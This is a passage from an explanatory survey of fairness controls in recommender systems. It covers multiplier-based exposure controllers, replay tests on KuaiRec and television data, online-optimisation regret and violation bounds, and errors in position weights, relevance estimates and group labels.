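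where $\bar\lambda_{t-1}$ is the average of the $B$ multipliers, each first limited to the range from 0 to $\phi$. It then updates every multiplier by

$$\lambda_t^b = \lambda_{t-1}^b + \gamma\left(\tau - s_t - \hat C_t^b\right).$$

The bracketed term is the end-of-period shortfall under forecast $b$. Suppose a late-night television channel has had no exposure by noon. The stationary controller boosts it for an afternoon audience that doesn't want it. The predictive controller doesn't increase the channel's boost if the channel is forecast to get enough exposure in the evening.

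To make the forecasts, Brantley and colleagues draw many artificial periods from historical data, preserving features such as the hour and the day of the week. They then compute the rankings that would have maximised the objective over those periods, and record how much progress remained at each point. The same historical context always gets the same ranking. Otherwise, the rankings could be chosen using knowledge of each artificial future, and the forecasts would include progress that a live controller couldn't achieve.

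If demand has no pattern, the natural forecast is that the rest of the period will deliver its proportional share. The bracket then equals the ordinary gap. The predictive controller's update adds this gap to the multiplier at every request, whereas the stationary controller sets its multiplier to the gain times the current gap. The basic predictive controller therefore includes an integral term, so it doesn't settle at a constant shortfall, but it can overshoot if the gain is too high.

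An operator can also prepare for a shift in demand without a full set of forecasts. The best rankings in hindsight use a single multiplier for the whole period, whatever the order of requests. On the reordered users, a stationary controller that starts at 0.14 with a gain of 0.005 delivers exactly 6.0 and loses only 0.4. Those settings are hand-picked, and they amount to a forecast of the right multiplier. If an operator's months resemble one another, that multiplier may be easier to predict than the exposure remaining at each hour. If the future is unlike the past, a controller with such a low gain would adjust slowly.

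*FARA* (2023) also plans ahead, but by computing several future lists for the same search query together. The hypothesis is that this gives better lists than optimising them greedily one at a time. Like the schedules in the previous section, this works only if users submit the query again.

### Tests on replayed data

Brantley and colleagues tested their controllers by replaying recorded or artificial requests. For comparison they ran an unconstrained ranker and an "oracle" that saw every request in advance. The three main tests were:

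| Data | Size | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 1,411 users, 2,062 videos | 1.1 and 3 times the usual exposure for two small groups | Stationary and predictive tie |
| Television viewing | 217 channels, 288 time slots | Twice the usual exposure for one late-night channel | Predictive wins |
| Synthetic | 8 items, 400 requests | Exposure for two groups, each relevant in a different half | Predictive close to the oracle |

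KuaiRec comes from the logs of Kuaishou's app. Of the full dataset's 3,327 videos, the researchers kept only those that every user had interacted with. This gave them a watch time for every user-video pair, so they could score any ranking, including ones the app had never shown. Relevance was half the fraction of the video that the user watched, capped at 1. Each group contained two videos, and the groups shared one video.

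The television data covers about 13,000 viewers over 19 weeks, and the researchers used the first 12 weeks. They defined a channel's hourly relevance as its audience divided by its own recent maximum. A tiny channel at its busiest hour therefore counts as much as a national channel at its busiest. This makes good timing unusually valuable and probably makes the predictive controller look better than it is.

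When the penalty for missing a target was low, the controllers all performed about the same. As the penalty rose, the myopic controller gave up substantially more utility than the others to meet the targets, as in the smaller example with alternating users, and it fell well behind on the overall objective in both real datasets.

The tie on KuaiRec makes sense because the requests had no pattern in time. A forecast could provide only the average, which the stationary controller already tracks. On television data, the predictive controller could save its boosts for the hours when people watched the late-night channel, and it beat the other two.

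The synthetic test isolates this effect. Four items are always the most relevant, and because only four positions count, they take all the exposure if the operator sets no goal. The other four items form two groups, one at its most relevant in the first half of the test and the other in the second. The predictive controller boosted each group in its better half. The other two controllers followed straight lines and couldn't separate the groups, though the stationary controller did better than the myopic one because of its tuned gain. The forecasts came from the same relevance scores used in the test, so this is the best case for forecasting.

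In a further test, on Last.fm, one set of users arrived in the first half and a different set in the second. The target was ten times the usual exposure for two artists, one moderately popular with each set. The predictive controller did worse when trained on shuffled data, which removed the order of arrival, than when it could learn the order. An operator risks similarly poor forecasts whenever users' habits change, for instance during an election campaign.

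The predictive controller is also harder to set up. It did well on both real datasets with more than 20 forecasts, though fewer sufficed on KuaiRec. For each violation cost, the researchers searched separately for the best settings of each controller, trying gains from 0.001 to 1,000. They updated the multipliers with Adam, a standard machine-learning method that averages recent steps and adapts their size, so the multiplier was not exactly the gain times the gap. Utility and exposure also had different position weights, which rules out plain sorting. These experiments therefore didn't test the special case where the controller can just boost and sort, although Morik's did.

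On this evidence, the stationary controller is the sensible default. Forecasts are worth using when demand rises and falls in a strong, reliable pattern. The television result supports this, but its test set has only 48 time slots and is noisy enough that the researchers ran one analysis 20 times and reported the median.

### Known relevance and users who never react

The controllers assume what Brantley's team calls full information. When a request arrives, the system knows the true relevance of every item and how much progress every possible ranking would make toward the target. The experiments met this assumption because the recorded watch times served as both the controller's predictions and the truth. A deployed system has only predictions. If it overestimates how many people look at third place, its tally will show C on target while C's real exposure falls short, and feedback can't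 correct an error in the tally. The control loop would also work with observed clicks, but the researchers left that to later work. Morik's team did learn relevance while ranking, though with simulated users.

In replay, earlier rankings also don't affect who arrives or what they like, although the distribution of requests may change over time. A real user who gets too many videos of the boosted group may leave early or stop coming back, while another may develop a taste for them. Replay understates the loss from the constraint in the first case and overstates it in the second. Usunier and colleagues make the same assumption for OFFR and acknowledge it as a limitation. Suppliers don't react in these tests either, although keeping them on the platform is one of the main reasons for giving them exposure.

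The researchers picked the groups arbitrarily and set the targets as multiples of existing exposure. This fairly tests whether a controller can meet a given target, and the stationary and predictive controllers can. It does not test whether tripling the exposure of two videos would benefit anyone. Answering that question requires learning the target itself from its long-run effects.

The goals were also few and narrow, with at most two constraints at a time on a handful of items. An operator with a hundred supplier groups would have a hundred multipliers, all changing at once and adding to the scores of overlapping items. Raising one group's exposure takes attention from the others, whose multipliers then rise. An operator would encounter such interactions early, and they are part of the range of controller designs that De Pasquale and colleagues call "largely unexplored".

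## What can be guaranteed when future requests are unknown

The stationary controller came within half a unit of C's target, but only for the requests in those examples. An operator that promises suppliers a share of exposure would want a bound that holds for future requests. Online optimisation, the mathematics of making repeated decisions without knowing the future, provides such bounds for two quantities.

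Regret is the utility lost compared with a benchmark chosen with knowledge of all requests. In the simplest version, the benchmark is the best single decision that meets the constraint, repeated every time. Cumulative violation is the shortfall from the target at the end:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a^* \mid x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t \mid x_t), \qquad \text{Violation}_T = \left(\tau - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t \mid x_t)\right)_{+}$$

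where $a^*$ is the benchmark decision. Neither number means much without the other. When 20 identical users rated C at 0.5, the best lottery would have earned 21.8 of utility. The stationary controller earned 21.9, so its regret was −0.1, but it managed this by leaving C half a unit short.

Theorists look for algorithms whose regret and violation both grow more slowly than $T$, so that the averages per request shrink towards zero. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, quadrupling the number of requests doubles the total regret and halves the regret per request.

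### Why a fixed penalty fails

Subtracting a fixed penalty $\delta$ for each unit by which a request falls short can't work in general. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) proved in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* that for any $\delta$, there are requests and a constraint for which gradient descent on the penalised objective lets either regret or violation grow in proportion to $T$.

In the running example, each unit of exposure for C lowers utility by 0.2, so with $\delta = 0.15$ the system incurs the penalty every time instead of providing the exposure. C ends up 300 units short after 1,000 requests and 3,000 short after 10,000. A much larger $\delta$ gets C its exposure, but a system restricted to fixed rankings then puts C second in every list. This loses 0.10 of utility per request, compared with 0.06 for the best lottery, and the total difference also grows in proportion to $T$.

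As Mahdavi and colleagues explain, the trouble is that $\delta$ ignores what has happened so far. Their algorithm replaces it with a multiplier that rises as violations accumulate, much as the stationary controller's does. (The violation cost $\phi$ is a different thing from $\delta$, since it applies to the final total.)

### The bounds over a million requests

Mahdavi and colleagues give several versions of their method, which trade regret against constraint violation. Yu and Neely (2016) improved on the basic version in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*.

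| Method | Regret | Violation | Both over a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, basic | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 1,000 and 32,000 |
| The same, for linear constraints | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 and 10,000 |
| The same, with no violation allowed | $T^{3/4}$ | 0 | 32,000 and 0 |
| Yu and Neely | $T^{1/2}$ | constant | 1,000 and a fixed amount |

Over a million requests, and up to constants, $T^{3/4}$ is about 3% of a unit per request and $T^{1/2}$ about 0.1%. C's target of 0.3 per request comes to 300,000 in total, so a $T^{3/4}$ shortfall of 32,000 is more than a tenth of the target. Over 1,000 requests, $T^{3/4}$ is 178 out of a target of 300, so the guarantee is very weak. The constants may also be well above 1, because they depend on the size of the decision space and on how steeply utility and progress can change. The bounds describe how fast the error per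 request shrinks as requests accumulate, and they aren't suitable as contract terms.

All the methods in the table allow utilities to change arbitrarily between requests, but they assume that the constraint function is fixed and known to the system in advance. They also require utility and constraint to have a convex structure, in which a mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted. This holds for lotteries over rankings but not for single rankings.

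Yu and Neely also need to assume the Slater condition, which requires some decision to meet every constraint with slack. C's floor of 0.3 satisfies it because always putting C second gives 0.5. A requirement of exactly equal exposure does not, because it amounts to two opposite inequalities that cannot both have slack. The earlier range of 38% to 42% for women's share of a housing advert's exposure satisfies the condition if the system can deliver 40%.

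Slack matters because it lets the system make up for past violations. Yu and Neely track these violations in a "virtual queue", which grows when a request falls short of the requirement and shrinks when one exceeds it. The queue's length acts as the multiplier. If some decision always shortens the queue, its length stays bounded however long the system runs.

### When requests can be adversarial

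A fixed constraint function is a strong assumption for a recommender because, with a goal such as showing a job advert to women, the requests affect both a decision's utility and how much it contributes to the target. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no algorithm in that situation can always match the best fixed strategy in hindsight while meeting the constraint.

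In a small game, a player makes a bold or a cautious move each round, and an opponent makes the round good or bad. A bold move always earns 1, but it adds 1 to a running penalty in a bad round and takes 1 off in a good round. A cautious move always takes 1 off the penalty, but it earns 0 in a good round and −1 in a bad one. The player must finish with an average penalty of zero or below.

If half of the rounds are bad, a player who is always bold meets the constraint and earns 1 per round. If all of them are bad, the player has to be cautious half of the time and earns 0 in those cautious rounds. The opponent starts with bad rounds and continues until the player has been bold in at most three quarters of them. A player who never drops to that share breaks the constraint. When the player reaches it, the opponent supplies an equal number of good rounds. Half of the rounds have now been bad,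 so the player could have earned 1 per round by always being bold, but the caution in the first half limits the average to 7/8. The opponent can repeat this indefinitely.

A recommender has a similar problem whenever it must decide whether to wait. In the earlier case, C needs 6.0 of exposure over 20 requests, and the first ten users rate it at 0.5. If the next ten rate C at 0.65, the best plan gives C nothing in the first half and loses 0.4. If they also rate C at 0.5, the best plan with fixed rankings must give C at least 1.0 by halfway and loses 1.2. A system that gives C that much by halfway loses at least 0.45 if the next ten users rate C at 0.65. No system can therefore match the best plan in both cases, and with a thousand times as many users the gap would be a thousand times as large.

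In this example the constraint function is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the benchmark, which can treat the two types of user differently. The bounds in the table would still hold against a benchmark that repeats one decision for everybody. But in recommendation, a single ranking for all users is not a very demanding benchmark, so a regret bound against it is a weaker guarantee.

Mannor and colleagues also found that, with a single constraint, the highest reward a player can attain in such games is the closed convex hull of the reward in hindsight. In the game above, this is a straight line from 1, when no rounds are bad, to 0, when all are. If half the rounds are bad, the player can guarantee only 1/2, although a player with hindsight could have earned 1.

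Another response is to weaken the benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the algorithm with a strategy that must meet its budget over every window of $K$ rounds. This strategy can't postpone a whole month's exposure to the last week, so the algorithm loses less by comparison when it doesn't postpone exposure either.

Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, kept the demanding benchmark and settled for a fraction of its reward. Their algorithm doesn't need to know whether the requests are random or adversarial. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, both regret and violation are of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. If an adversary picks them, violation is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the algorithm earns at least

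$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

of the benchmark's reward, less a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. Here $\rho$ is the slack in the Slater condition, the largest margin by which some strategy meets all the constraints.

The algorithm normally uses multipliers to balance reward against constraint violations. If violations grow too large, it enters a recovery phase and makes only safe decisions. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it never needs the recovery phase when requests are random.

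For C the safest decision is first place, which exceeds the floor of 0.3 by a slack $\rho$ of 0.7, so the guaranteed fraction is 0.7/1.7, or 41%. Putting C first in every list would earn 0.9 of utility per request, which is 83% of the best lottery's 1.09. The theorem guarantees less than this simple policy earns because it must also hold for problems where safe decisions earn nothing. With a floor of 0.9, the guaranteed fraction would be only 9%. When the slack is below about $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.03 for a million requests, bounds that depend on $1/\rho$ become useless. For random requests, the algorithm then guarantees only regret and violation of order $T^{3/4}$.

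Real traffic is probably closer to random than to adversarial, since users aren't trying to defeat the controller. But requests aren't independent draws, because weekends, holidays and news affect them. The theory gives a good guarantee for independent requests and a poor one for adversarial requests, and real traffic falls between the two.

### When a good week can't cancel a bad one

All of these violation measures let a surplus offset a shortfall. If a group is due 100 units of exposure a week and gets 150 one week and 50 the next, its cumulative violation is zero. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, use a stricter measure, which adds up the shortfalls and ignores the surpluses:

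$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{\tau}{T} - c_t\right)_{+}$$

Under this measure, the group's violation is 50. Yi and colleagues achieve regret of order $T^{1/2}$ with strict violation of order $T^{1/4}$, or about 32 over a million rounds. They modify Yu and Neely's queue so that violations lengthen it but surpluses never shorten it. A group that is ahead therefore doesn't lose its boost. (Yu and Neely's own method also has a $T^{1/4}$ bound when the Slater condition fails, but under the looser measure.)

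An operator would want the strict measure when a bad week does harm that a good week can't undo. A small supplier may be unable to pay its staff after a week without sales, and reliable information about how to vote is little use after the election. The looser measure seems fine for a music service that wants half of its artists to be local.

The operator also has to choose what counts as a round. If each request is a round and the system shows fixed rankings, C can be exactly on target overall and still fall 0.3 short in two requests out of five, which adds up to a strict violation of 120 per 1,000 requests. The system can avoid this only by putting C second every time, which loses the benefit of letting requests compensate for one another. Weekly rounds keep most of that benefit, but a year has only 52 of them, too few for bounds that describe behaviour over many rounds to guarantee much.

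### Fairness objectives with a regret bound

The results so far concern general decisions. Usunier's team proved one for rankings, with goals in the form of concave welfare functions or penalties in place of a target. Their algorithm, OFFR, is an online version of the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly asks in which direction the objective rises fastest. When the objective is a sum of logarithms of users' utilities and items' exposures, the score of item $j$ for user $i$ is

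$$\frac{r_{i,j}}{\eta + \hat u_i} + \frac{\beta}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\eta + \hat v_j},$$

where $\hat u_i$ is the user's average utility so far, $\hat v_j$ the item's average exposure, $m$ the number of items, $\beta$ the weight on items and $\eta$ a small constant. The score is the amount the objective would gain per unit of extra exposure for $j$ to $i$. The system sorts by these scores and updates the averages, so each request takes one sort and the system stores only a few running totals.

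Usunier and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the objective and its best possible value shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. They assume that users arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the system knows the value of each item to each user. The bound also contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of users, so it is not very informative until the typical user has returned many times.

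For about the first 1,000 requests per user in the Last.fm simulation, OFFR did better than a method that recomputes every user's rankings together. The other method then caught up. That is a lot of requests for one user, so the early lead is probably what matters in practice. The welfare objective was close to its final trade-off after ten requests per user.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, focus on the worst-off provider, such as the brand or publisher with the least exposure. They maximise

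$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{utility}_t + \lambda \min_p \frac{e_p}{\gamma_p},$$

where $e_p$ counts how often provider $p$'s items appear in any list during the period. The weight $\gamma_p$ is proportional to the number of items the provider offers, so a provider with ten times the catalogue needs ten times the exposure to count as equally well off. It also serves as a ceiling, and a provider that reaches it drops out of the lists until the period ends.

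P-MMF keeps one score adjustment per provider and updates it after every request to favour providers with less exposure. This is fast because there are far fewer providers than items. Each request took 20 to 40 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the time barely rose as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items.

Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. They define the objective as an average per request, but the bound makes sense only for the total, because a bound on an average is uninformative if it grows with $T$. On a small sample of Yelp data, where they could compute the best solution in hindsight, P-MMF had lower regret than two competing online methods, and its regret fell as the period grew longer.

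The main tests used Yelp, two Amazon product categories and the games shop Steam, with periods of 256 requests and lists of 5, 10 or 20 items. P-MMF had the highest combined score in all twelve comparisons. It beat the best alternative by 10.9% in one comparison on Steam and by 2% or less in the other eleven. One of the closest alternatives was a simple rule that boosts each provider according to its gap in exposure, so most of the benefit seems to come from having feedback at all.

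Like OFFR, P-MMF has no target. Because its regret bound covers utility and fairness together, the bound can't show which of them suffered.

### Two extensions from 2026

Operators in finance may have contracts that promise each kind of content a share of the top position. For this case, Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, designed a proportional controller at the bank JPMorganChase. It adds

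$$\alpha \cdot (\tau_i - \text{share}_i) \cdot \frac{\sigma_i}{\text{time remaining}}$$

to the predicted click rate of category $i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the prediction model's uncertainty about that rate. The idea is to move content mainly where the model is unsure, since overruling a shaky prediction should cost less than overruling a firm one. The system then draws a random score for each category around its adjusted prediction and sorts by the results.

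In a simulation with five categories, each with a target share of 20%, the gaps between actual and target shares totaled 25 percentage points without the controller and 2.4 with it. The controller reduced predicted engagement by 2.6%. A rule that demoted categories above their quota left gaps totaling 7.3 points and reduced predicted engagement by 9.9%. With predictions trained on real data from Kuaishou, the controller cut the total gap from 12.2 points to 1.0 and reduced predicted engagement by only 0.2%. Two versions that learned a policy by trial and error did worse in both tests.

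Chinta and colleagues claim no guarantee of convergence, and the controller failed in one of their tests. When they added a second, heavily weighted boost for diversity, the gaps grew to 63 points, far worse than with no control. They also didn't compare FARE with FairCo, P-MMF, or a version of itself that ignores uncertainty, so nobody knows yet whether the uncertainty term helps. The paper's formula counts the remaining time in impressions, which would make the boost negligible until the last few of the simulation's 100,000 impressions, so the code presumably uses some other scale.

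*Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, from Spotify, also gives bounds for its multiplier updates within a single list. Each of the $K$ places in a playlist counts as a round, and the target is a minimum contribution from a designated set of tracks. With step size $\eta$, and leaving out logarithms, the shortfall is at most of order $1/\eta$ and the regret at most of order

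$$\frac{1}{\eta} + \eta K + \sigma K^{3/2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much each choice changes the relevance of the remaining tracks. A larger step enforces the target more firmly but can cost more relevance.

These bounds are weak for a real playlist. With the usual choice of $\eta = 1/\sqrt{K}$, the shortfall can reach about 7 in a list of 50, which could be most of the target. The last term in the regret grows faster than the length of the list, so it is small only if $\sigma$ is tiny. The proof also treats changes in relevance as random noise with mean zero, although a listener who has just heard three similar songs may well want a fourth less.

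The live test, which covered about a million users and 600,000 personalised playlists, is much better evidence. The designated tracks' share of listening rose by 5.44% relative to a control group, compared with 3.60% for a fixed weight, and total listening didn't fall. Users skipped 0.16% more tracks than the control group, compared with 0.42% more with the fixed weight. The researchers withheld what the designated tracks had in common, so outsiders can't tell whom the constraint benefited. The gain in share also doesn't show how often individual playlists met their targets.

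### The future that the benchmark shares

Most of these theorems assume that predicted relevance is correct, and all of them evaluate the benchmark on the requests that actually arrived. Evaluating it on those requests is reasonable for a router or an advertising auction, where one decision has little effect on what arrives next. In a recommender system, each ranking changes later users and suppliers, so a different policy would have faced different requests.

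Suppose C's supplier gets too little exposure in the first half of the year and closes its account. C is then missing from every later request for the benchmark as well, so its departure adds nothing to regret in the second half. Users who leave are also missing from both sides of the comparison. If the boosts drive away the people who dislike C's group most, the remaining requests become easier, and the measured loss per request may fall.

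Allowing adversarial requests doesn't solve this, because the benchmark is still evaluated on the sequence that the system's rankings produced. In Castiglioni's setting, the environment may react to everything the system has done, which could include a supplier leaving. The benchmark is then evaluated without that supplier, even though the supplier might have stayed under a better policy.

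## When exposure, relevance or group membership is measured wrongly

Feedback can't correct an error in the controller's own tally, so an operator can meet a target on paper and miss it in fact.

### Position weights

Suppose users give second place 0.3 of the attention they give first place, but the operator has assumed 0.5. To reach C's target of 0.3 average exposure per list, the system puts C second in 60% of lists and records an exposure of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. C actually receives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Over 1,000 requests, C gets 180 units of exposure instead of 300, and the controller doesn't correct the shortfall because the gap it records is close to zero. C would need second place in every list to receive the full 0.3.

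Stating the goal as a share helps a little, because the wrong weight also inflates B's recorded exposure. C's recorded share is still 20%, while its true share is 14%.

The same mistake can also lower the target. Operators often estimate relevance by dividing an item's click rate by the probability that users looked at it. C gets clicks from 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of users in second place. Dividing this by the assumed viewing probability of 0.5 gives C an estimated relevance of 0.3 instead of 0.5. B's estimate likewise falls to 0.42, while A, in first place, keeps its 0.8. Under equal opportunity, C's fair share of exposure then drops from 25% to about 20%.

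Published position weights differ enough to matter when measuring exposure. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) uses a model in which attention shrinks by a constant factor from each position to the next. With a factor of 0.8, the last of ten positions gets 3.0% of the list's exposure, compared with 6.4% under the DCG weights.

An operator can measure the weights instead of assuming them. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) lists eye-tracking, swap experiments and "intervention harvesting", which compares past rankings that happened to put the same item in different places. In a swap experiment, the system exchanges two items on a random sample of requests. If A's click rate falls from 80% in first place to 24% in second, second place has a weight of 0.3. The users in the sample see slightly worse lists, but this seems worthwhile because every exposure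 target depends on the weights.

Even well-measured weights can misstate exposure when a list contains an outlier, an item that stands out from its neighbours, such as a paper with far more citations than the others on the page. An outlier draws extra attention wherever it sits. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, argue that nobody can tell whether a lottery over rankings is fair if it includes such lists. Because one table of probabilities can correspond to several lotteries, their method, FELIX, can shuffle items between rankings until fewer rankings contain an outlier. In their tests, it did so without lowering utility or fairness.

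Random errors do much less harm than a wrong weight, because they mostly cancel. If C's recorded exposure is randomly about 0.1 too high or too low on each request, the total after 10,000 requests is typically off by about 10 units, whereas the wrong weight for second place leaves C 1,200 units short.

Random errors make the multiplier unsteady because, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, the standard update adds every error to the stored multiplier. Their method moves the multiplier only part of the way towards a newly computed value at each step. In tests that included a fair-ranking task, this gave steadier multipliers and smaller constraint violations, but it can't remove bias in the measurements.

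### Relevance and uncertain merit

FairCo, the controller from Morik's team, divides each item's exposure by its estimated relevance. If C's estimated relevance is 0.3 but its true relevance is 0.5, C appears to get two thirds more exposure per unit of relevance than it does, so FairCo boosts it too little.

Such errors mostly affect items that users seldom see, because the system learns about an item from people's responses to it. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, models trained on past behaviour can systematically underestimate creators who previously had little exposure. Those creators then rank lower and generate less data, so the error persists.

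An operator can keep this error out of the target by setting the target independently of the model, as Chinta and colleagues do with contractual shares at JPMorganChase. The system may still deliver the exposure on the wrong requests. An operator that wants exposure to follow merit cannot set its target this way.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose to randomise the ranking in line with the system's uncertainty. They replace each relevance estimate with a probability distribution. A ranking method is then fair to degree $\theta$, between 0 and 1, if for every item $j$ and every $k$,

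$$P(j \text{ is ranked in the top } k) \;\ge\; \theta \times P(j \text{ is among the } k \text{ most relevant items}).$$

Suppose C is new, and its relevance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. The average is 0.5, so sorting always puts C third. But C has an even chance of being more relevant than B, which has a long record and a known relevance of 0.7. Full fairness ($\theta = 1$) therefore puts C second in half of the lists. With $\theta = 0.6$, C has to be second in only 30% of them.

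Full fairness is easy to compute. The system draws a plausible relevance for each item from its distribution and sorts the items by these draws, a technique called Thompson sampling. For a lower $\theta$, it can mix these rankings with the one sorted by expected relevance, or it can solve a linear programme like the one for C's floor, which loses less utility than mixing.

In the example, full fairness lowers expected utility from 1.15 to 1.10, but it increases what the operator gains by learning more about C. With or without the fairness requirement, an operator that knew C's relevance would rank C correctly and expect 1.1625. That knowledge would raise expected utility by 0.0125 for an operator that simply sorts and by 0.0625, five times as much, for one that must be fair. Singh and colleagues give a similar example with job candidates and suggest that fairness rules can encourage operators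 to collect better data on neglected groups, though they haven't proved that this holds in general.

They tested how much fairness lowers ranking quality when ranking 40 films by average rating after seeing only a tenth of the ratings. Full fairness lowered quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under other settings. They note that the industry would consider 2% substantial.

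The researchers also built a paper recommender for a 2020 conference. It showed sorted lists to 213 attendees and fairly ranked lists to 248. They counted a paper as exposed only if the user reached the page of five papers that included it, so the result didn't depend on assumed position weights. Fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and attendees in both groups viewed about 10.8 pages on average.

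Users with fair lists read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, though they bookmarked almost twice as many. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out that fair lists reduce engagement.

The method depends on the accuracy of the distributions. If a model wrongly gives C a narrow distribution around a low value, randomising hardly helps. At the conference, the researchers set the uncertainty by assumption, making it wide enough that every paper had a reasonable chance of being highly relevant to somebody. They argue that such judgements belong in the distribution, where others can inspect them. That is fair, but the operator still has to choose how much uncertainty to assume, and that choice can determine most of the outcome.

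The definition also depends only on the order of merit. Under full fairness, an item with a 1% chance of being a sensation gets first place at most 1% of the time, even if its expected value is the highest. Singh and colleagues reply that an operator who wants to take such risks should define merit as the chance of a sensation.

### Group labels

To apply a constraint to a group, an operator needs to know who belongs to it. Suppliers may misreport their size, and the law may forbid collecting data on race or religion. Operators then infer membership, as Meta does for race when it checks its housing adverts.

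The obvious method, giving every item its most likely label and treating the labels as correct, can produce unbalanced rankings. Suppose 40% of the items labelled "small supplier" really come from large ones, and 10% of those labelled "large" really come from small ones. A list with ten items of each label then contains, on average, seven items from small suppliers and thirteen from large ones.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use the probabilities directly. An item with a 60% chance of coming from a small supplier counts as 0.6 of a small-supplier item, as in the earlier spam goal. Their constraints limit the expected number of items from each group in the first $k$ places, for every $k$. They also extend the method to constraints weighted by position, which are closer to limits on exposure.

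Some error is unavoidable. If every item is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the first two places go to the same group half of the time, whatever the system does. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that when a group is limited to half of the first $k$ places, their method with high probability gives it at most about $1 + 1/\sqrt{k}$ times that limit, ignoring constants and logarithms. This would allow the group 55 of the first 100 places instead of 50, but three of the first four instead of two. They also prove that no method can do much better.

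The omitted constants are so large that, for the 25-item lists in the experiments, the full bound would allow one group to take every place. The experiments used a far smaller allowance, so the support for the method on short lists comes from the test results.

One test used artificial data with the error rates from the example, 40% for the minority and 10% for the majority. Item values were random and unrelated to group. On a scale where 1 means equal representation, the results under strict constraints were:

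| Method | Fairness |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.75 |
| Three existing methods, using the most likely labels | 0.68 or less |
| Mehrotra and Vishnoi, using probabilities | 0.81 |

An operator that trusted the labels would therefore have done better with no constraint. Singh and Joachims's method was one of the three that backfired. Using probabilities kept at least 98% of the maximum utility.

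Treating inaccurate labels as correct can still be better than imposing no constraint. In a test that inferred the gender and race of chess players from their names, every method improved on the unconstrained ranking, with existing methods reaching 0.61 and the new one 0.67. This was despite poor inferred probabilities. Only 31% of the players given more than a 75% chance of being non-white men actually were. Before imposing a constraint, an operator should at least check the error rates for each group on a sample with known labels.

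The theory assumes that errors are random and independent. A large supplier that registers as several small ones violates this assumption, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi say that strategic errors need a different model.

Constraints help little with attributes on which the operator has no information. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) constrained rankings by age and sex and then measured fairness by housing status, for which the constraints provided no guarantee. The paper argues that adding random noise to the ranking can give a more balanced result across unknown attributes. However, noise also moves some relevant items down and does not guarantee any particular level of exposure.

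Estimating a group's total is easier than labelling each item. *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results* (Jänich, 2025) uses quantification, which estimates how common a group is without deciding which items belong to it. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of items from small suppliers and 10% of all others. If it flags 22% of the items shown, small suppliers' true share of those items is 20%, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22.

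However, the 70% and 10% may not hold among the items shown, because a ranker doesn't pick items at random. Jänich re-estimates the correction on extra data that went through a similar selection. In tests on Wikipedia articles, this gave more reliable estimates than counting the classifier's labels. An operator could use this method to audit a controller's tally, but the controller would still need a label or a probability for each item it boosts.

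### Candidates that never arrive

Retrieval can make even a long-term target impossible to meet. Suppose it finds C for only one request in four. Even if C then ranks first every time, its exposure averages 0.25 per request, below a target of 0.3. The controller keeps raising C's multiplier until it reaches the violation cost. If that cost is above 0.3, C ranks first whenever it is retrieved, which lowers utility by 0.25 on each of those lists, and its exposure still misses the target.

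This failure shows up in the tally, but it is harder to see when the operator measures fairness among the candidates. If a group supplies 10% of the relevant items in the catalogue but only 2% of those that survive retrieval, a re-ranker can give the group 2% of the exposure and still satisfy equal opportunity among the candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) calls such a candidate set "irrecoverably unfair".

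Wang and Joachims address this by retrieving candidates from each group separately. The operator chooses how many relevant candidates each group should supply on average. For every cut-off, the system estimates from past clicks how many relevant items the group's top candidates would contain, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then picks the smallest cut-off such that this cautious estimate meets the requirement there and at all larger cut-offs. With a probability the operator sets, such as 90%, the group supplies enough relevant candidates on average, even if the retrieval model is biased against it.

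They tested this rule on 30,000 web-search queries with simulated clicks, treating pages that nobody had clicked as the disadvantaged group. As they made the retrieval model less accurate for that group, only this rule and their more conservative variant always found enough relevant pages. A similar method without the safety margin failed more often for the disadvantaged group, where the estimates were noisiest.

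The guarantee requires a longer candidate list, especially for groups with little data, which slows the final ranker. Wang and Joachims count this as an advantage, because the operator now bears the consequences of its own ignorance and has a reason to reduce it. The guarantee doesn't cover every request, and it needs correct group labels and position weights. If the operator overestimates how much attention low positions get, it will underestimate the relevance of items there and retrieve more candidates than necessary. If it underestimates that attention, it may retrieve too few from the group.

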